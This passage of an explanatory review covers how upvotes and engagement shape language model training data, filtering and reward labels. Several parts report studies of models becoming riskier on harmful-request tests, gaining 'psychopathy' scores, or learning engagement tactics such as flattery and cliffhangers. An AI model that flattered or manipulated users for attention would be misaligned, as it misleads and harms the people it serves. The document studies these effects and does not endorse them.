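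They combined these with 100,000 examples from OpenHermes 2.5, a set of mostly synthetic instructions and answers, to make 200,000 positive examples. The negative examples were 200,000 random web pages. They trained fastText, a simple and fast classifier that uses only words and pairs of words, on these examples and kept the top-scoring 10% of a large web crawl.

The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models on differently filtered text and gave them 22 tests, with scores rescaled so that 0 means guessing and 100 means perfect. A comparable model trained without a classifier to filter its text scored 38.3. The ELI5 and OpenHermes filter raised the score to 41.0. The score fell to 37.5 when the classifier's positive examples were a mixture like GPT-3's, to 35.7 when they were Wikipedia, and to 34.7 when they were OpenWebText2, a collection of pages that Reddit users had upvoted.

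In *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021), Leo Gao trained models on equal amounts of text, filtered with varying strictness for resemblance to OpenWebText2. Gururangan and colleagues report that aggressive filtering reduced performance. With the ELI5 and OpenHermes classifier, however, keeping the top 10% of pages worked better than keeping 15% or 20%. Both methods rely partly on Reddit votes, so the explanatory question-and-answer format is a more likely explanation for the classifier's success than popularity. *DataComp-LM* also reports that filtering by PageRank, which measures how central a site is in the web's network of links, was no better than random sampling.

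The classifier is still in use. *GneissWeb* (2025) used it alongside a second classifier, trained partly on pages that a language model had rated highly for educational value. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes it among current filtering methods. Other filters don't use human approval. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (Seo, Kim et al., 2025) discards documents with an unusual balance of common and rare words. This method outperformed a standard filter based on a small language model's predictions and took about a thousandth of the computing time.

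Corpora also contain forum text itself, though the published shares are usually small. About 3% of *Dolma* (2024), an open corpus of three trillion tokens, comes from Reddit. Commercial developers pay for access to forum text. Reddit announced agreements with Google and OpenAI in 2024, and its stock-market filing that year valued the data-licensing contracts it had signed in January at $203 million. Reddit's data interface supplies scores with the text, so licensees can also use the votes, for instance as labels for a reward model.

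### How much influence the votes have

A classifier trained on upvoted text may learn very little about what earns upvotes. The ELI5 classifier is trained to distinguish popular answers from random web pages, not from unpopular answers in the same subreddit. Most of what it can learn is therefore how explanations differ from other kinds of web text, such as shopping pages.

Some simple mathematics separates the two influences. Let $p_{\text{pool}}(x)$ be how common a text $x$ is in the pool that people voted on, $p_{\text{web}}(x)$ how common it is on the web, and $V$ the event that a text passes the vote rule. With equal numbers of positive and negative examples, an ideal classifier learns

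$$\log\frac{s(x)}{1-s(x)}=\underbrace{\log\frac{p_{\text{pool}}(x)}{p_{\text{web}}(x)}}_{\text{choice of source}}+\underbrace{\log\frac{P(V\mid x)}{P(V)}}_{\text{votes}}$$

The source term doesn't depend on votes. The vote term has an upper limit because $P(V \mid x)$ can't exceed 1. Suppose that 80% of all texts pass. A kind of text that always passes then has its probability multiplied by only 1/0.8, or 1.25, while spam that passes 1% of the time has its probability divided by 80. A lenient rule can therefore penalise unpopular text heavily but can't do much to promote popular text, which supports the common defence that a low threshold mainly removes rubbish.

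If only 10% of texts pass a vote filter, the share of a popular kind of text can grow up to tenfold. Radford and colleagues don't report what share of links reached 3 karma, so it is hard to say how lenient WebText's rule was. The ELI5 rule keeps one answer from each thread with at least three comments, so at most a third pass, and the votes could triple the odds of a favoured style or raise them further. The OpenHermes examples dilute this effect. *DataComp-LM* compared different sources of examples but did not vary the vote rule. To measure the rule's effect, researchers could train one classifier on top-scoring ELI5 answers and another on randomly chosen ones, then compare the text each selects.

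Filtering by votes can reduce the amount of angry text. *Dolma* removed Reddit comments with fewer than 3 votes, partly because research had linked low scores to emotionally charged exchanges. It also removed comments shorter than 500 characters, which excludes most one-line jokes and insults whatever their score. A classifier for educational value, like the one in *GneissWeb*, probably gives lower scores to viral text too, since outraged posts rarely resemble lessons, though this effect is inferred rather than measured.

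This evidence suggests that vote-based filters are more likely to make a corpus formal, newsy or explanatory than angry. The filtering studies mostly tested knowledge and reasoning, so they provide little evidence on whether the filters also change how a model responds by default. Experiments that train models on popular posts address that question more directly.

### Looking up votes when answering

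A chatbot that looks up posts while answering can also favour popular text, even if it learned nothing from votes. Reddit Answers, Reddit's own AI search, retrieves posts and comments and combines them into one reply. In a 2026 audit, Goyal and colleagues condensed real posts from 20 advice and support subreddits into 10,000 questions and asked Reddit Answers each one three times. They then compared the comments it used with others from the same threads.

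Popularity was the strongest predictor of whether a comment was selected. A rise of one standard deviation in a comment's rank by score within its thread multiplied its odds of selection by 2.88. The typical selected comment outscored 91% of its thread, while the typical rejected one outscored 45%. Comments with a score of zero or below made up 5.1% of all comments but only 0.5% of those selected. Early comments were also more likely to be selected. The system may not use scores directly, since popular comments may also answer the question better, although the result held up when the researchers checked for this.

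Voters slightly preferred more toxic comments, but the selection offset this. Among comments with similar scores, positions and ages, more toxic ones were slightly less likely to appear (odds ratio 0.95). Personal accounts did badly in both the voting and the selection, and the rewriting removed most of what remained. Words such as "I" and "my" fell from 3.3% of the text in the quoted comments to 0.06% in the answers.

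Nearly all the variation between repeated answers came from retrieval. In the larger subreddits, when two runs retrieved the same sources, the answers were almost identical 90% of the time. A change to the votes or the search software could therefore change the answers the same day, without retraining, so this is not absorption. A habit that comes from pretraining should remain when the model has no access to search.

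The audit also tested OpenAI's GPT-5, a general-purpose model from 2025, on 1,000 of the same questions. When search was optional, GPT-5 searched the web for only 20% of them. When the researchers required it to search for every question, 7 of its 2,065 citations pointed to Reddit. If GPT-5's advice sounds like Reddit, its training is a more likely cause than its search results.

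## What training on popular posts does to a model

Vote-based corpus filters mostly favour news pages and explanations, but a developer can also train a model on popular posts themselves. *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (Shuo Xing, Junyuan Hong and colleagues, revised October 2026) tested the effects of doing so. The researchers took finished chat models and gave them further next-word training, called continual pretraining, on different sets of Twitter posts.

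### How the experiment worked

Xing and colleagues defined junk in two ways. Under the engagement definition, a junk tweet had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 interactions, such as likes, reposts and replies, while a control tweet had more than 100 tokens and no interactions. Under the content definition, a GPT model labelled a tweet as junk if it contained things like conspiracy theories, clickbait or boasts about a perfect lifestyle, and as high quality if it was accurate and well reasoned. Three researchers labelled a sample by hand to check the GPT model's labels.

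Each set contained 1.22 million tokens, or roughly ten novels' worth of text. The four models were Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion and with 0.5 billion, and Qwen 3 with 4 billion. The researchers trained each model for three passes through its set. Training on raw text weakens a chat model's ability to follow instructions, so they then briefly fine-tuned every model on ordinary requests and answers, using supervised learning. They did the same with a baseline model that had not been trained on the tweets.

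The researchers used four main tests. ARC consists of school science questions, and its harder part is called ARC-Challenge. RULER tests whether a model can find and combine information in a long document. AdvBench contains harmful requests. GPT-4o rated how risky the model's replies to them were, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale with a maximum of 100. TRAIT is a personality test that presents situations in which the model must choose what to do.

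### How the scores changed with the dose

The clearest results come from Llama 3 8B under the engagement definition. When asked to reason step by step, the model scored 72.1% on ARC-Challenge after training on control tweets alone. Its score fell as junk replaced the control tweets, to 71.2% at one-fifth junk, 69.3% at half, 64.1% at four-fifths and 57.2% at all junk. On a RULER task that asks for the most common words in a long list, the score fell from 83.7 to 52.3. The steady decline on ARC is good evidence that the junk caused the damage, because a single bad training run would be unlikely to produce it.

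Llama was also the most sensitive of the four models. On the same science questions, all-junk training lowered the scores of Qwen 2.5 7B from 88.0% to 83.5%, Qwen 3 4B from 90.3% to 86.4%, and the smallest Qwen from 38.1% to 31.4%. In a later run, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3's score on ARC-Challenge dropped about five points, but the run compared the junk-trained model only with the original, so further training on any text might have caused some of that drop.

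Junk tweets chosen for their content, which a GPT model had judged to be sensational or empty, hurt reasoning less than short, popular tweets did. Training on the content-based junk lowered Llama's ARC-Challenge score from 76.6% to 67.7%, and mixing in one-fifth good tweets removed the whole loss.

When Llama got a question wrong after training on engagement junk, it had usually answered without writing out any reasoning, although the prompt had asked for it. Of the findings, this one most resembles absorption of the platform's incentives. But the experiment doesn't establish that Twitter rewards posts for leaving out reasoning, because the posts it rewards may just happen to contain none.

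### Popularity without length

Under the engagement definition, a tweet must be both short and popular to count as junk, so the effects of length and popularity are mixed. Xing and colleagues therefore repeated the Llama experiment with each criterion alone. In the popularity-only version, tweets could be any length, but junk tweets had more than 500 interactions and control tweets had none. This comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of popularity, the platform's own signal. Each cell below gives the score after training on control tweets, then the score after training on junk.

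| Selection rule | ARC-Challenge with reasoning | RULER | AdvBench risk (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 75.2 → 65.2 | 90.1 → 73.2 | 61.2 → 89.8 |
| Popularity only | 70.7 → 54.1 | 83.9 → 70.2 | 64.8 → 71.2 |
| Both | 72.1 → 57.2 | 89.7 → 71.0 | 68.0 → 88.8 |

Selecting posts for popularity alone lowered the reasoning score by 16.6 points, slightly more than selecting for both popularity and short length. Popularity had much less effect on safety, raising the risk score by 6.4 points, compared with 28.6 for short length. Most of the headline rise in harmful answers therefore comes from training on short texts, which has little to do with what a platform rewards.

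The types of errors also differ. After training on short tweets regardless of popularity, Llama failed 402 of the 1,172 ARC-Challenge questions and wrote no reasoning in about 120 of those failures. After training on tweets that were both short and popular, it failed 501 and wrote no reasoning in about 375. The no-reasoning counts are approximate because a language model sorted the errors, but the gap between them is too large for sorting mistakes to explain.

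Popular and ignored tweets also differ in who wrote them and what they are about. A celebrity's dull remark can get 500 likes, while a thoughtful post from an account with three followers gets none. Xing and colleagues make this point, and it is one of their reasons for combining popularity with length. They say they wanted to capture engagement that comes from the content, and they treat shortness as a rough sign of shallow content. But the combined measure mixes in the effects of short text, and using popularity alone mixes in the effects of who wrote the tweet. Comparing popular and ignored tweets of similar length by the same authors on the same topics would avoid both problems.

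The control tweets also contained more duplicates. About 14% were exact copies of other tweets in the set, compared with 5% of the junk tweets, and about 21% were near-copies, compared with about 6%. A long, repeated tweet that nobody liked may well be spam or an automated notice. The junk tweets were angrier, more negative and more likely to use "I" and "me". The researchers say these differences might explain the damage, but they haven't tested whether any of them caused it.

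### Damage from other text

Further training can harm a finished chat model even when the text is good. To measure this, Xing and colleagues repeated the Llama experiment with random tweets and with C4, a cleaned collection of ordinary web pages.

| Further training text | ARC-Challenge with reasoning | RULER | AdvBench risk (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| Long, ignored tweets | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
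| Web pages (C4) | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Random tweets | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Short, popular tweets | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

Further training on short popular tweets lowered Llama's reasoning score by 20 points. Further training on ordinary web pages lowered it by 10.6 points, so about half of that drop occurs even without junk data. On long documents, web pages lowered performance only a little, while random tweets caused most of the drop that popular tweets did. About half of the tweets in the collection had 30 tokens or fewer, so training on such short texts may be enough to explain the long-document drop.

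Popularity does seem to matter for reasoning. Only about 3% of the tweets in the collection had more than 500 interactions, so a random sample contains few popular ones. Llama scored 66.8% after training on random tweets, much closer to its score after ignored tweets of any length (70.7%) than to its score after popular tweets of any length (54.1%). Something about popular tweets made the model worse at reasoning, though it isn't clear what. A developer who copied the site without looking at like counts would get something more like the random sample, so the extra damage from popularity would be small.

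Another possible explanation is that popular tweets are less like Llama's own writing. In a study of supervised fine-tuning, *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) had either GPT-4.1 or a small Qwen model rewrite a set of answers, then trained that same Qwen model on each version. The GPT-4.1 rewrites lowered its score on GPQA, a test of advanced science questions, more than its own rewrites did. Rewrites by Claude Sonnet 5 also lowered it, while rewrites by a larger Qwen model did little harm, so the quality of the writer wasn't the problem. Training on unfamiliar writing can apparently damage a model's abilities, whatever the writing contains. To rule this out for tweets, researchers could match the popular and ignored sets by the probability the starting model assigns them.

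The damage also depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. At a tenth of the usual rate, Llama scored 91.9 on RULER after control tweets and 87.6 after junk. At ten times the usual rate, it scored 40.3 and 11.6, so even the control tweets did severe damage. Llama scored lower after junk than after control tweets at all three rates, which supports the claim that junk does more harm but not any particular estimate of how much more.

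Xing and colleagues report that the junk tweets had as varied a vocabulary as the control tweets and fewer duplicates, so repetition can't explain the decline. They say they are concerned with later updates, for which a developer may choose fresh material from a few sources, rather than pretraining from scratch, where other text would dilute the tweets. By their count, social and user-generated text makes up about 17% of *The Pile*, though they don't offer this as an estimate for commercial models. They also warn against applying the results to Reddit, where posts are often longer and contain more argument. These limits make the experiment weaker evidence about the chatbots that people use, because their developers are unlikely to finish training on viral tweets alone.

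### The personality scores

Attention-grabbing claims about models becoming psychopaths rest on the TRAIT results, which are the least secure part of the experiment. Llama's psychopathy score was 2.2 before the extra training, 39.7 after training on the control tweets, which were long and had no likes, and 75.7 after training on engagement junk. The junk-trained model scored far higher than the control model, but the control model's score still rose about half as much.

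The rise was also mostly confined to Llama. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 0.3 after control tweets and 1.1 after junk, and Qwen 3 4B scored 0.8 and 2.1. The smallest Qwen scored 4.4 after control tweets and 12.2 after junk, but it had scored 9.5 before this training. Even Llama's scores didn't closely track the share of junk in the training data, since it scored lower with half junk (29.4) than with none. Some of the changes were pleasant, including a rise in extraversion.

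Xing and colleagues defend the test by noting that it has a model choose actions in concrete situations rather than describe itself, and that its designers checked whether rewording changed the results. This defense answers a common complaint about giving questionnaires to language models, but it doesn't explain why one model changed so much and another hardly at all. The researchers also didn't report trait scores for the popularity-only comparison, so readers can't tell whether popularity or short length caused the changes.

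None of the tests measured whether a model used tactics to hold a user's attention. A model can get worse at science questions without adding teasers to its answers, flattering users or provoking them. The experiment supports the claim that selecting text by engagement can change a model's defaults, but it doesn't show whether the model became more engaging. Raters who don't know which model wrote each answer could test this by scoring ordinary answers for teasers, flattery and provocation.

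### Partial recovery

The researchers tried to repair the junk-trained Llama in three ways. When asked to criticise and rewrite its own answers, the model skipped fewer steps but made more errors overall. Six rounds of criticism from GPT-4o-mini instead reduced the skipping to about the baseline rate. That result is hard to interpret because GPT-4o-mini also supplied facts and logic.

Their second method was more supervised fine-tuning. They increased it from 5,000 examples to 50,000, using a public dataset called Alpaca, which gave the repair data 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk data. The model still scored 17.3 points below the baseline on ARC-Challenge (originally about 20) and 9 points below on RULER (originally about 23), and it was 17.4 points riskier on AdvBench (originally about 27). It had recovered well over half of its lost long-document ability but hardly any of its lost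 reasoning ability. The third method, further training on up to 2.4 million tokens of clean web text, helped less.

Xing and colleagues' experiment establishes that a small amount of generic fine-tuning wasn't enough to repair the damage, but their conclusion that the damage is deeply internalised is too strong. Alpaca dates from 2023 and consists largely of short answers, so it is poorly suited to teaching a model to reason at length again. Clean web text had lowered Llama's reasoning score, so more of it was unlikely to restore it. The control model would also have started below the baseline, but the researchers didn't report how well the same repair worked on it. A better repair might use worked solutions, or reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

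### Comments that resemble popular comments

For a second experiment, reported in *Characterizing AI Manipulation Risks in Brazilian YouTube Climate Discourse*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2025) collected 2.7 million Portuguese comments on climate videos. Emotional comments tended to get more likes, while informative ones got more replies. The team then fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on the most-liked 10% of comments and another on random comments, had both write new comments, and measured how many likes those were predicted to get.

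For each new comment, the researchers found the most similar real comment and looked up its likes, rather than posting the new one. These likes averaged 7.25 for the model trained on popular comments and 2.20 for the other model.

This estimate is shaky. Using the three most similar comments lowers the first figure to 4.90, and using four raises it to 7.96. The fourth comments must therefore have averaged about 17 likes, so a few very popular ones are probably having a large effect on the result. The popular model's comments were also less similar to their nearest real matches (0.79, where 1 is identical in meaning) than the other model's (0.89), which makes the like counts taken from those matches less reliable. Likes on YouTube also depend on when a comment appears and how the site ranks it, and the method accounts for neither when it scores a new comment. Still, the popular model had the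 higher estimate however many matches the researchers used.

Another part of the study suggests that length may matter too. A Portuguese language model identified which of two random comments had more likes 88% of the time, but when the comments had similar lengths, its accuracy fell to 49%, no better than guessing. Other models reached about 75% on those pairs, so the wording does carry some information about popularity. But a model trained on popular comments might gain predicted likes partly by writing comments of a more popular length.

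Dong and colleagues trained their model to write YouTube comments and then asked it for YouTube comments. The gain, if real, shows that the model can imitate what it was trained on, but doesn't show that the training affects its other writing. The result still matters for anyone worried about automated propaganda, the concern the study was meant to address.

A habit learned from one kind of text doesn't always carry over to others. de la Fuente and Conmy trained a small Qwen model on maths solutions that put the final answer in a box, and it boxed only 10.3% of its answers to other questions. Adding the sentence "I always put my final answer in \boxed{}" to each training answer raised the figure to 94.5%. An irrelevant sentence in the same place raised it from 10.3% to 62.5%, which the researchers can't explain. Whether the style of popular comments spreads to ordinary answers may therefore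 depend on details of the training data that are easy to overlook.

### When social media text helps

Training on social media can also be useful, depending on what the model is for. In *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026), Bück-Kaeffer, Sarangi and colleagues wanted models that could stand in for people in simulated social networks. They grouped real users into 25 types, based on what the users wrote and which posts they liked or shared. For each of four base models, they trained 25 small add-ons, each on the data from one type of user.

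On SimBench, a benchmark that compares models' answers to opinion questions with the spread of human answers, the average score rose from −34.9 to −26.9 for Qwen 2.5 7B, from −3.4 to 1.8 for Gemma 3 4B and from −0.1 to 1.1 for Llama 3.1 8B. It fell slightly, from 13.2 to 12.5, for a Llama model that other researchers had already trained on human psychology experiments. The gains for Gemma and Llama 3.1 were smaller than or similar to the usual variation between add-ons, so the rise in three of the four models is weaker evidence of improvement than it seems.

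The tuned Qwen also wrote less like a chatbot. A detector classified its discussion threads as machine-written 95.3% of the time, compared with 99.99% for the original Qwen. In the simulations, agents running on the tuned model changed their opinions nearly four times as often as agents running on the original (0.210 against 0.057). The original Qwen's agents had all started with the same answer to two of the three survey questions, despite having different personality descriptions, so there was little disagreement among them.

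The two sides of this comparison differ in more than their training data, because one used 25 different add-ons and the other used one model with 25 or more descriptions. Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues also had no human network to compare the simulations with, and they say that livelier opinion changes aren't necessarily more realistic. More importantly for platform incentives, they didn't select posts by popularity. Their results concern the effect of learning to write like social media users, which a model could do just as well from a site with no likes. The results do suggest that whether data counts as "junk" depends on its use, since the same tweets could be bad for a company that wants a careful science tutor and good for a researcher who wants a believable crowd.

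### Whether the effects survive post-training

The Twitter experiment started with finished chat models and ended with a little fine-tuning. Commercial developers normally do a lot of post-training after training a model on web text, and that post-training might remove the effects.

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested whether 32 cognitive biases in language models, such as being influenced by an irrelevant number in a question, come from pretraining or fine-tuning. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on their own instruction data and on each other's, running each combination three times with different random settings. Models with the same pretrained starting point had more similar patterns of bias than models fine-tuned on the same instruction data, which suggests that the biases come more from pretraining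 than from the instruction data. A second comparison, using Llama 2 and Mistral, supported the same conclusion.

Christian and colleagues found a similar inheritance in reward models. But neither study isolates the effect of the pretraining text, because OLMo and T5 also differ in size and design, and any of these differences could produce the pattern. The biases were mostly weak before fine-tuning and became visible only afterwards. Itzhak and colleagues propose that pretraining creates a latent bias that fine-tuning brings out. This fits their results, but they didn't measure it directly. Being swayed by irrelevant numbers is also very different from favoring outrage.

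Pretraining different models on controlled text gives cleaner evidence. Tice and colleagues found that documents about well-behaved AI still had an effect after post-training, and they also varied when the documents were added. Adding them throughout pretraining led to a 13.2% rate of misaligned choices after post-training. Adding about a tenth as many in the last 1% of training led to a rate nearly as low, 15.2%. Before post-training, late documents had a larger effect than early ones. The same was true of documents about badly behaved AI. Some late additions of these documents left the model worse even after post-training, although spreading the same kind of document throughout pretraining had not.

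The models in the Twitter experiment were trained on the tweets near the end, with only a small round of fine-tuning afterward. Tice and colleagues found that text influenced models most at this stage, so the same tweets scattered through a large corpus would probably have less effect. The comparison isn't exact, since the documents Tice and colleagues used, unlike the tweets, described how an AI behaves, and their post-training left out the reinforcement learning that large developers now use.

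Later training can also erase a behaviour without any obvious sign. De la Fuente and Conmy studied a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to apply a philosophy of impermanence in its answers, which made it less likely to act selfishly in test scenarios. Further fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated requests removed much of this behaviour but left the model's abilities intact, so a developer could also remove a bad habit learned from platform data by accident. The behaviour lasted better if the model had read documents about the philosophy before seeing examples of it. This suggests that a tendency learned partly from pretraining-style text is harder to remove than one learned from fine-tuning alone.

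An earlier experiment supports the suggestion by Tice and colleagues that bad text in pretraining can make a habit easier to remove. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. More 4chan text made the base models more toxic. But when the researchers steered the models away from toxicity by adjusting their internal activity while they generated text, the models trained on some 4chan text were less toxic than those trained on none. Past a certain amount, more 4chan text made the steered models more toxic again.

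Their explanation concerns how a network stores ideas. It represents each one as a direction in a space, and if there are more ideas than dimensions, some directions must overlap. For $N$ ideas in $M$ dimensions, the largest overlap between any two is at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{N-M}{(N-1)M}}$$

where 0 means completely separate and 1 means identical. In the researchers' toy model, 12 patterns had to share 4 dimensions, so the largest overlap had to be at least 0.43. Patterns that were rare in the training data overlapped most with others, and they became more distinct as the researchers added examples. A model that has rarely seen abuse may likewise store it mixed up with harmless ideas, so that suppressing one damages the other.

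The benefit appeared only when Li and colleagues took deliberate steps to reduce toxicity. Developers already know to do that, but they may not think to reduce a model's habit of using cliffhangers. If their users' ratings reward that habit, post-training will reinforce it.

A tendency can also fade during pretraining and return afterward. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) added five copies of some test questions to the first 2 billion tokens of a 25-billion-token training run. The models' scores on those tests jumped, but the advantage shrank almost to zero as training continued. It returned after fine-tuning or reinforcement learning on clean data. With fine-tuning, it applied only to the leaked tests, while with reinforcement learning it extended to similar tests that hadn't leaked. Remembering an answer is different from picking up a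 style, and no one has run the same experiment with popular posts. But a developer who finds no trace of a platform's style in a pretrained model should still check the finished assistant.

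## Upvotes used as preference labels

Votes can also enter training after pretraining, as labels for a reward model. A forum thread typically has one question, several answers and a vote count for each answer. Researchers take two answers to the same question, mark the one with more votes as preferred, and fit a reward model to many such pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula. The labels are free and there are millions of them. But this method treats the votes as direct comparisons, when nobody asked the voters to compare the two answers and many of them probably read only one.

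### Votes as practice for human feedback

In 2020, researchers used Reddit votes to train DialogRPT, a program that ranks replies. A year later, Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic applied the idea to general-purpose assistants in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They wanted to use fewer expensive human comparisons, so they added a stage called preference model pretraining between ordinary pretraining and training on human comparisons. "Preference model" is their name for a reward model.

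Their largest source was Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where the person who asked can mark one answer as accepted. Each answer got a score:

$$\text{score}=\text{round}\big(\log_2(1+\text{upvotes})\big)+a$$

where $a$ is 1 if the asker accepted the answer and 0 otherwise. Answers with negative votes got −1. Take an accepted answer with 14 upvotes. The logarithm of 15 is about 3.9, which rounds to 4, and acceptance brings the score to 5. A rival with 20 upvotes scores only 4, so the accepted answer counts as better despite having fewer votes. If the asker had accepted neither, both would score 4 and the researchers would not have paired them. The logarithm and the rounding discard small leads, and acceptance is worth about as much as a doubling of the votes.

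For Reddit, the researchers took pairs of comment threads that were identical except for the last comment, and labelled the thread whose last comment had more upvotes as better. They used only subreddits they considered high quality, ranging from AskHistorians to Showerthoughts. They don't describe correcting for how long each comment had been visible. Reddit provided 1.1 million training pairs, compared with 5.8 million from Stack Exchange. Another 1.4 million came from Wikipedia, where the version of a passage left after an editor undid suspected vandalism was labelled as better.

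Askell and colleagues then trained the models on small amounts of data from seven tasks, including one where people had ranked summaries. With 500 pairs per task, the extra stage clearly raised average accuracy for models above about a billion parameters, but didn't appear to help smaller ones. The gain was smaller with 5,000 pairs. Training on Wikipedia edits, which involve no votes, also helped, so some of the benefit probably comes from general practice at telling better text from worse.

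Initial training on forum votes worked best when the models learned less about the forum's exact ranking. The researchers taught them separately that A is good and that B is bad, rather than that A beats B. This raised later accuracy by an average of 5 percentage points with 500 pairs and 2 points with 5,000. Askell and colleagues suggest that a model trained on a full ranking has to unlearn it when the next task ranks things differently. In an artificial test with made-up symbols, training first on a sufficiently scrambled ranking was worse than skipping that training. Later human comparisons can apparently override forum voters' preferences, given enough data. The experiments measured how well the reward models judged text but did not use them to train an assistant, so they don't show whether any of those preferences would affect a chatbot's answers.

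### Correcting for the head start of early comments

Comments posted early collect more votes because more people see them. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues built from Reddit, tries to correct for this by including a pair of comments only if the later one has the higher score. Its documentation, Hugging Face's *Stanford Human Preferences Dataset (SHP)*, describes about 385,000 pairs from 18 subreddits where people ask questions, such as askculinary, legaladvice and askphysics.

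Suppose someone asks how to stop rice sticking to the pan. Comment A appears at 9:00 and reaches a score of 40, and comment B appears at 11:00 and reaches 65. B scored higher despite having two fewer hours to collect votes, so SHP records it as preferred. If B had reached only 25, the dataset would leave the pair out, because A's lead might come from its head start.

A comment's score is roughly the number of people who read it multiplied by the share who approved, net of those who disapproved. If B had no more readers than A, its higher score must mean a larger share approved. The rule removes the advantage of being posted earlier, but B can still have more readers, because Reddit's default order moves well-received comments up the page and a later comment may arrive just before a rush of visitors. If 1,000 people read A and 2,000 read B, SHP would label B as preferred because it scored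 65 to A's 40, even though B's net approval rate is 3.25% and A's is 4%.

SHP's documentation also warns of herding. A high public score attracts further upvotes, so the total may differ from what it would be if people voted without seeing the score. Herding is one of the few ways the platform's design, rather than its users' taste, directly affects the label.

Under this rule, the first comment in a thread can never be the preferred one, however good it is, and the last can never be the rejected one. A reward model might therefore learn to favour signs that a comment was posted late, such as responses to points others have made, though nobody seems to have tested this.

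A plain preference label also hides the size of the lead. Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, give the example of an SHP thread about cutting the sugar in cheesecake, where four comments scored 101, 15, 14 and 9. Standard training treats the lead of 15 over 14 like the lead of 101 over 9. They instead estimate the probability that people prefer the first of two comments, with scores $v_1$ and $v_2$, as

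$$\frac{v_1+1}{v_1+v_2+2}$$

which gives 0.91 for 101 against 9, and 0.52 for 15 against 14. This is more sensible than treating both as certain, but it takes each vote to be an independent choice between the two comments. Herding makes the larger figure too confident.

### What a vote measures

SHP's creators intended the label to reflect helpfulness, and chose subreddits where they expected voters to value it. A model trained on the pairs picks the higher-scoring comment in 72–73% of new pairs, so the votes follow some pattern, though not necessarily helpfulness. The creators say that the preferred comment isn't necessarily the more factual one, since most comments cite nothing. AskHistorians, where moderators expect citations, supplies less than 1% of the pairs, while three subreddits about engineering, cooking and baking supply 42%.

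In one thread that Cho and colleagues reproduce, a user asks why the same shower water feels different on the head and the body. The top comment, with 6,018 votes, explains how skin senses the transfer of heat. Another, with 21 votes, says that nerves are unevenly distributed and tells the reader to google "human homunculus". It outscored a longer comment, with 9 votes, about how hair absorbs heat and holds water. Cho and colleagues regard the 21-vote comment as engaging rather than clear, and note that it can still enter the data as a preferred answer.

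*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compared SHP with six other preference datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. The researchers used software to find recurring differences between the two answers in a pair and a language model to describe each difference. They then used a regression to estimate how much each one changed an answer's chance of winning, with the difference in length held constant. In SHP's Reddit data, offering anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance raised the chance of winning by 10 percentage points. The gain was 8 points for a definite, unqualified answer, 7 for slang, and 3 for a joke or one-liner in place of advice.

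Some of these preferences also appear outside Reddit. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human choices between chatbot answers, answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question did 14 points worse, so a preference for confident answers can arise without upvotes. A preference for informality and jokes is more likely to be specific to Reddit, because the people who judged answers for HH-RLHF and another dataset, PRISM, disliked both. But the datasets also differ in who wrote the answers. People wrote those in SHP and language models wrote the others, and readers may welcome a joke from a stranger on a forum but find it irritating from a chatbot. Movva and colleagues also note that their results are correlations.

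The finding about anecdotes conflicts with the audit by Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan, in which voters in advice and support threads favoured formal writing over personal experience. The two studies cover different subreddits, and SHP includes only pairs in which the later comment scored higher. Either difference could explain the conflict. The first would matter more for training, because it would mean that votes reflect different preferences in different subreddits.

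### One site, many standards

In *COMPO*, Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) tested how much the subreddit matters. They collected about 1.4 million training pairs from 187 subreddits on politics, gender, history, science and finance. They used SHP's timing rule and also required the preferred comment to have at least twice the votes of the other. They then trained one reward model with the subreddit's name as input and one without it.

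Including the community's name raised accuracy only a little, from 63.3% to 64.5% on gender, from 63.4% to 64.2% on politics and from 66.1% to 66.2% on science. Most of what these models learned about votes was either common to all the communities or apparent from the question.

The subreddit's name made more difference to the answers a model wrote. The researchers tuned Llama 2 7B on the pairs with and without the name, then asked GPT-4 which model's answer would get more upvotes in that subreddit. GPT-4 chose the answer from the model with the name 62% of the time for history, 60% for politics and 55% for gender. When the researchers gave that same model the name of a random subreddit, its political answers beat those it wrote for the correct one only 41% of the time. Human judges also chose the model with the name more often (46.5% to 37.1%, the rest ties). But both GPT-4 and the human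 judges were guessing how a community would vote, and many of the humans had to browse the subreddit first to get to know it.

*VALUESCOPE* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2024) makes a more direct comparison by varying the tone of real comments while keeping their content the same. A language model rewrote each comment in five versions, for example from very toxic to very supportive, and a separate model for each subreddit predicted the votes each version would get. A supportive tone raised the predicted score much more in askscience than in its parody, shittyaskscience. In the political subreddits, formal and neutral versions did about equally well, but predicted scores dropped steeply as comments became more casual, the opposite of the overall preference for slang in SHP. These are predicted votes for artificial comments, from models that ranked pairs of real comments correctly about 74% of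 the time. The models were more accurate when given the comment's time and the post's title, which suggests that timing still affects votes.

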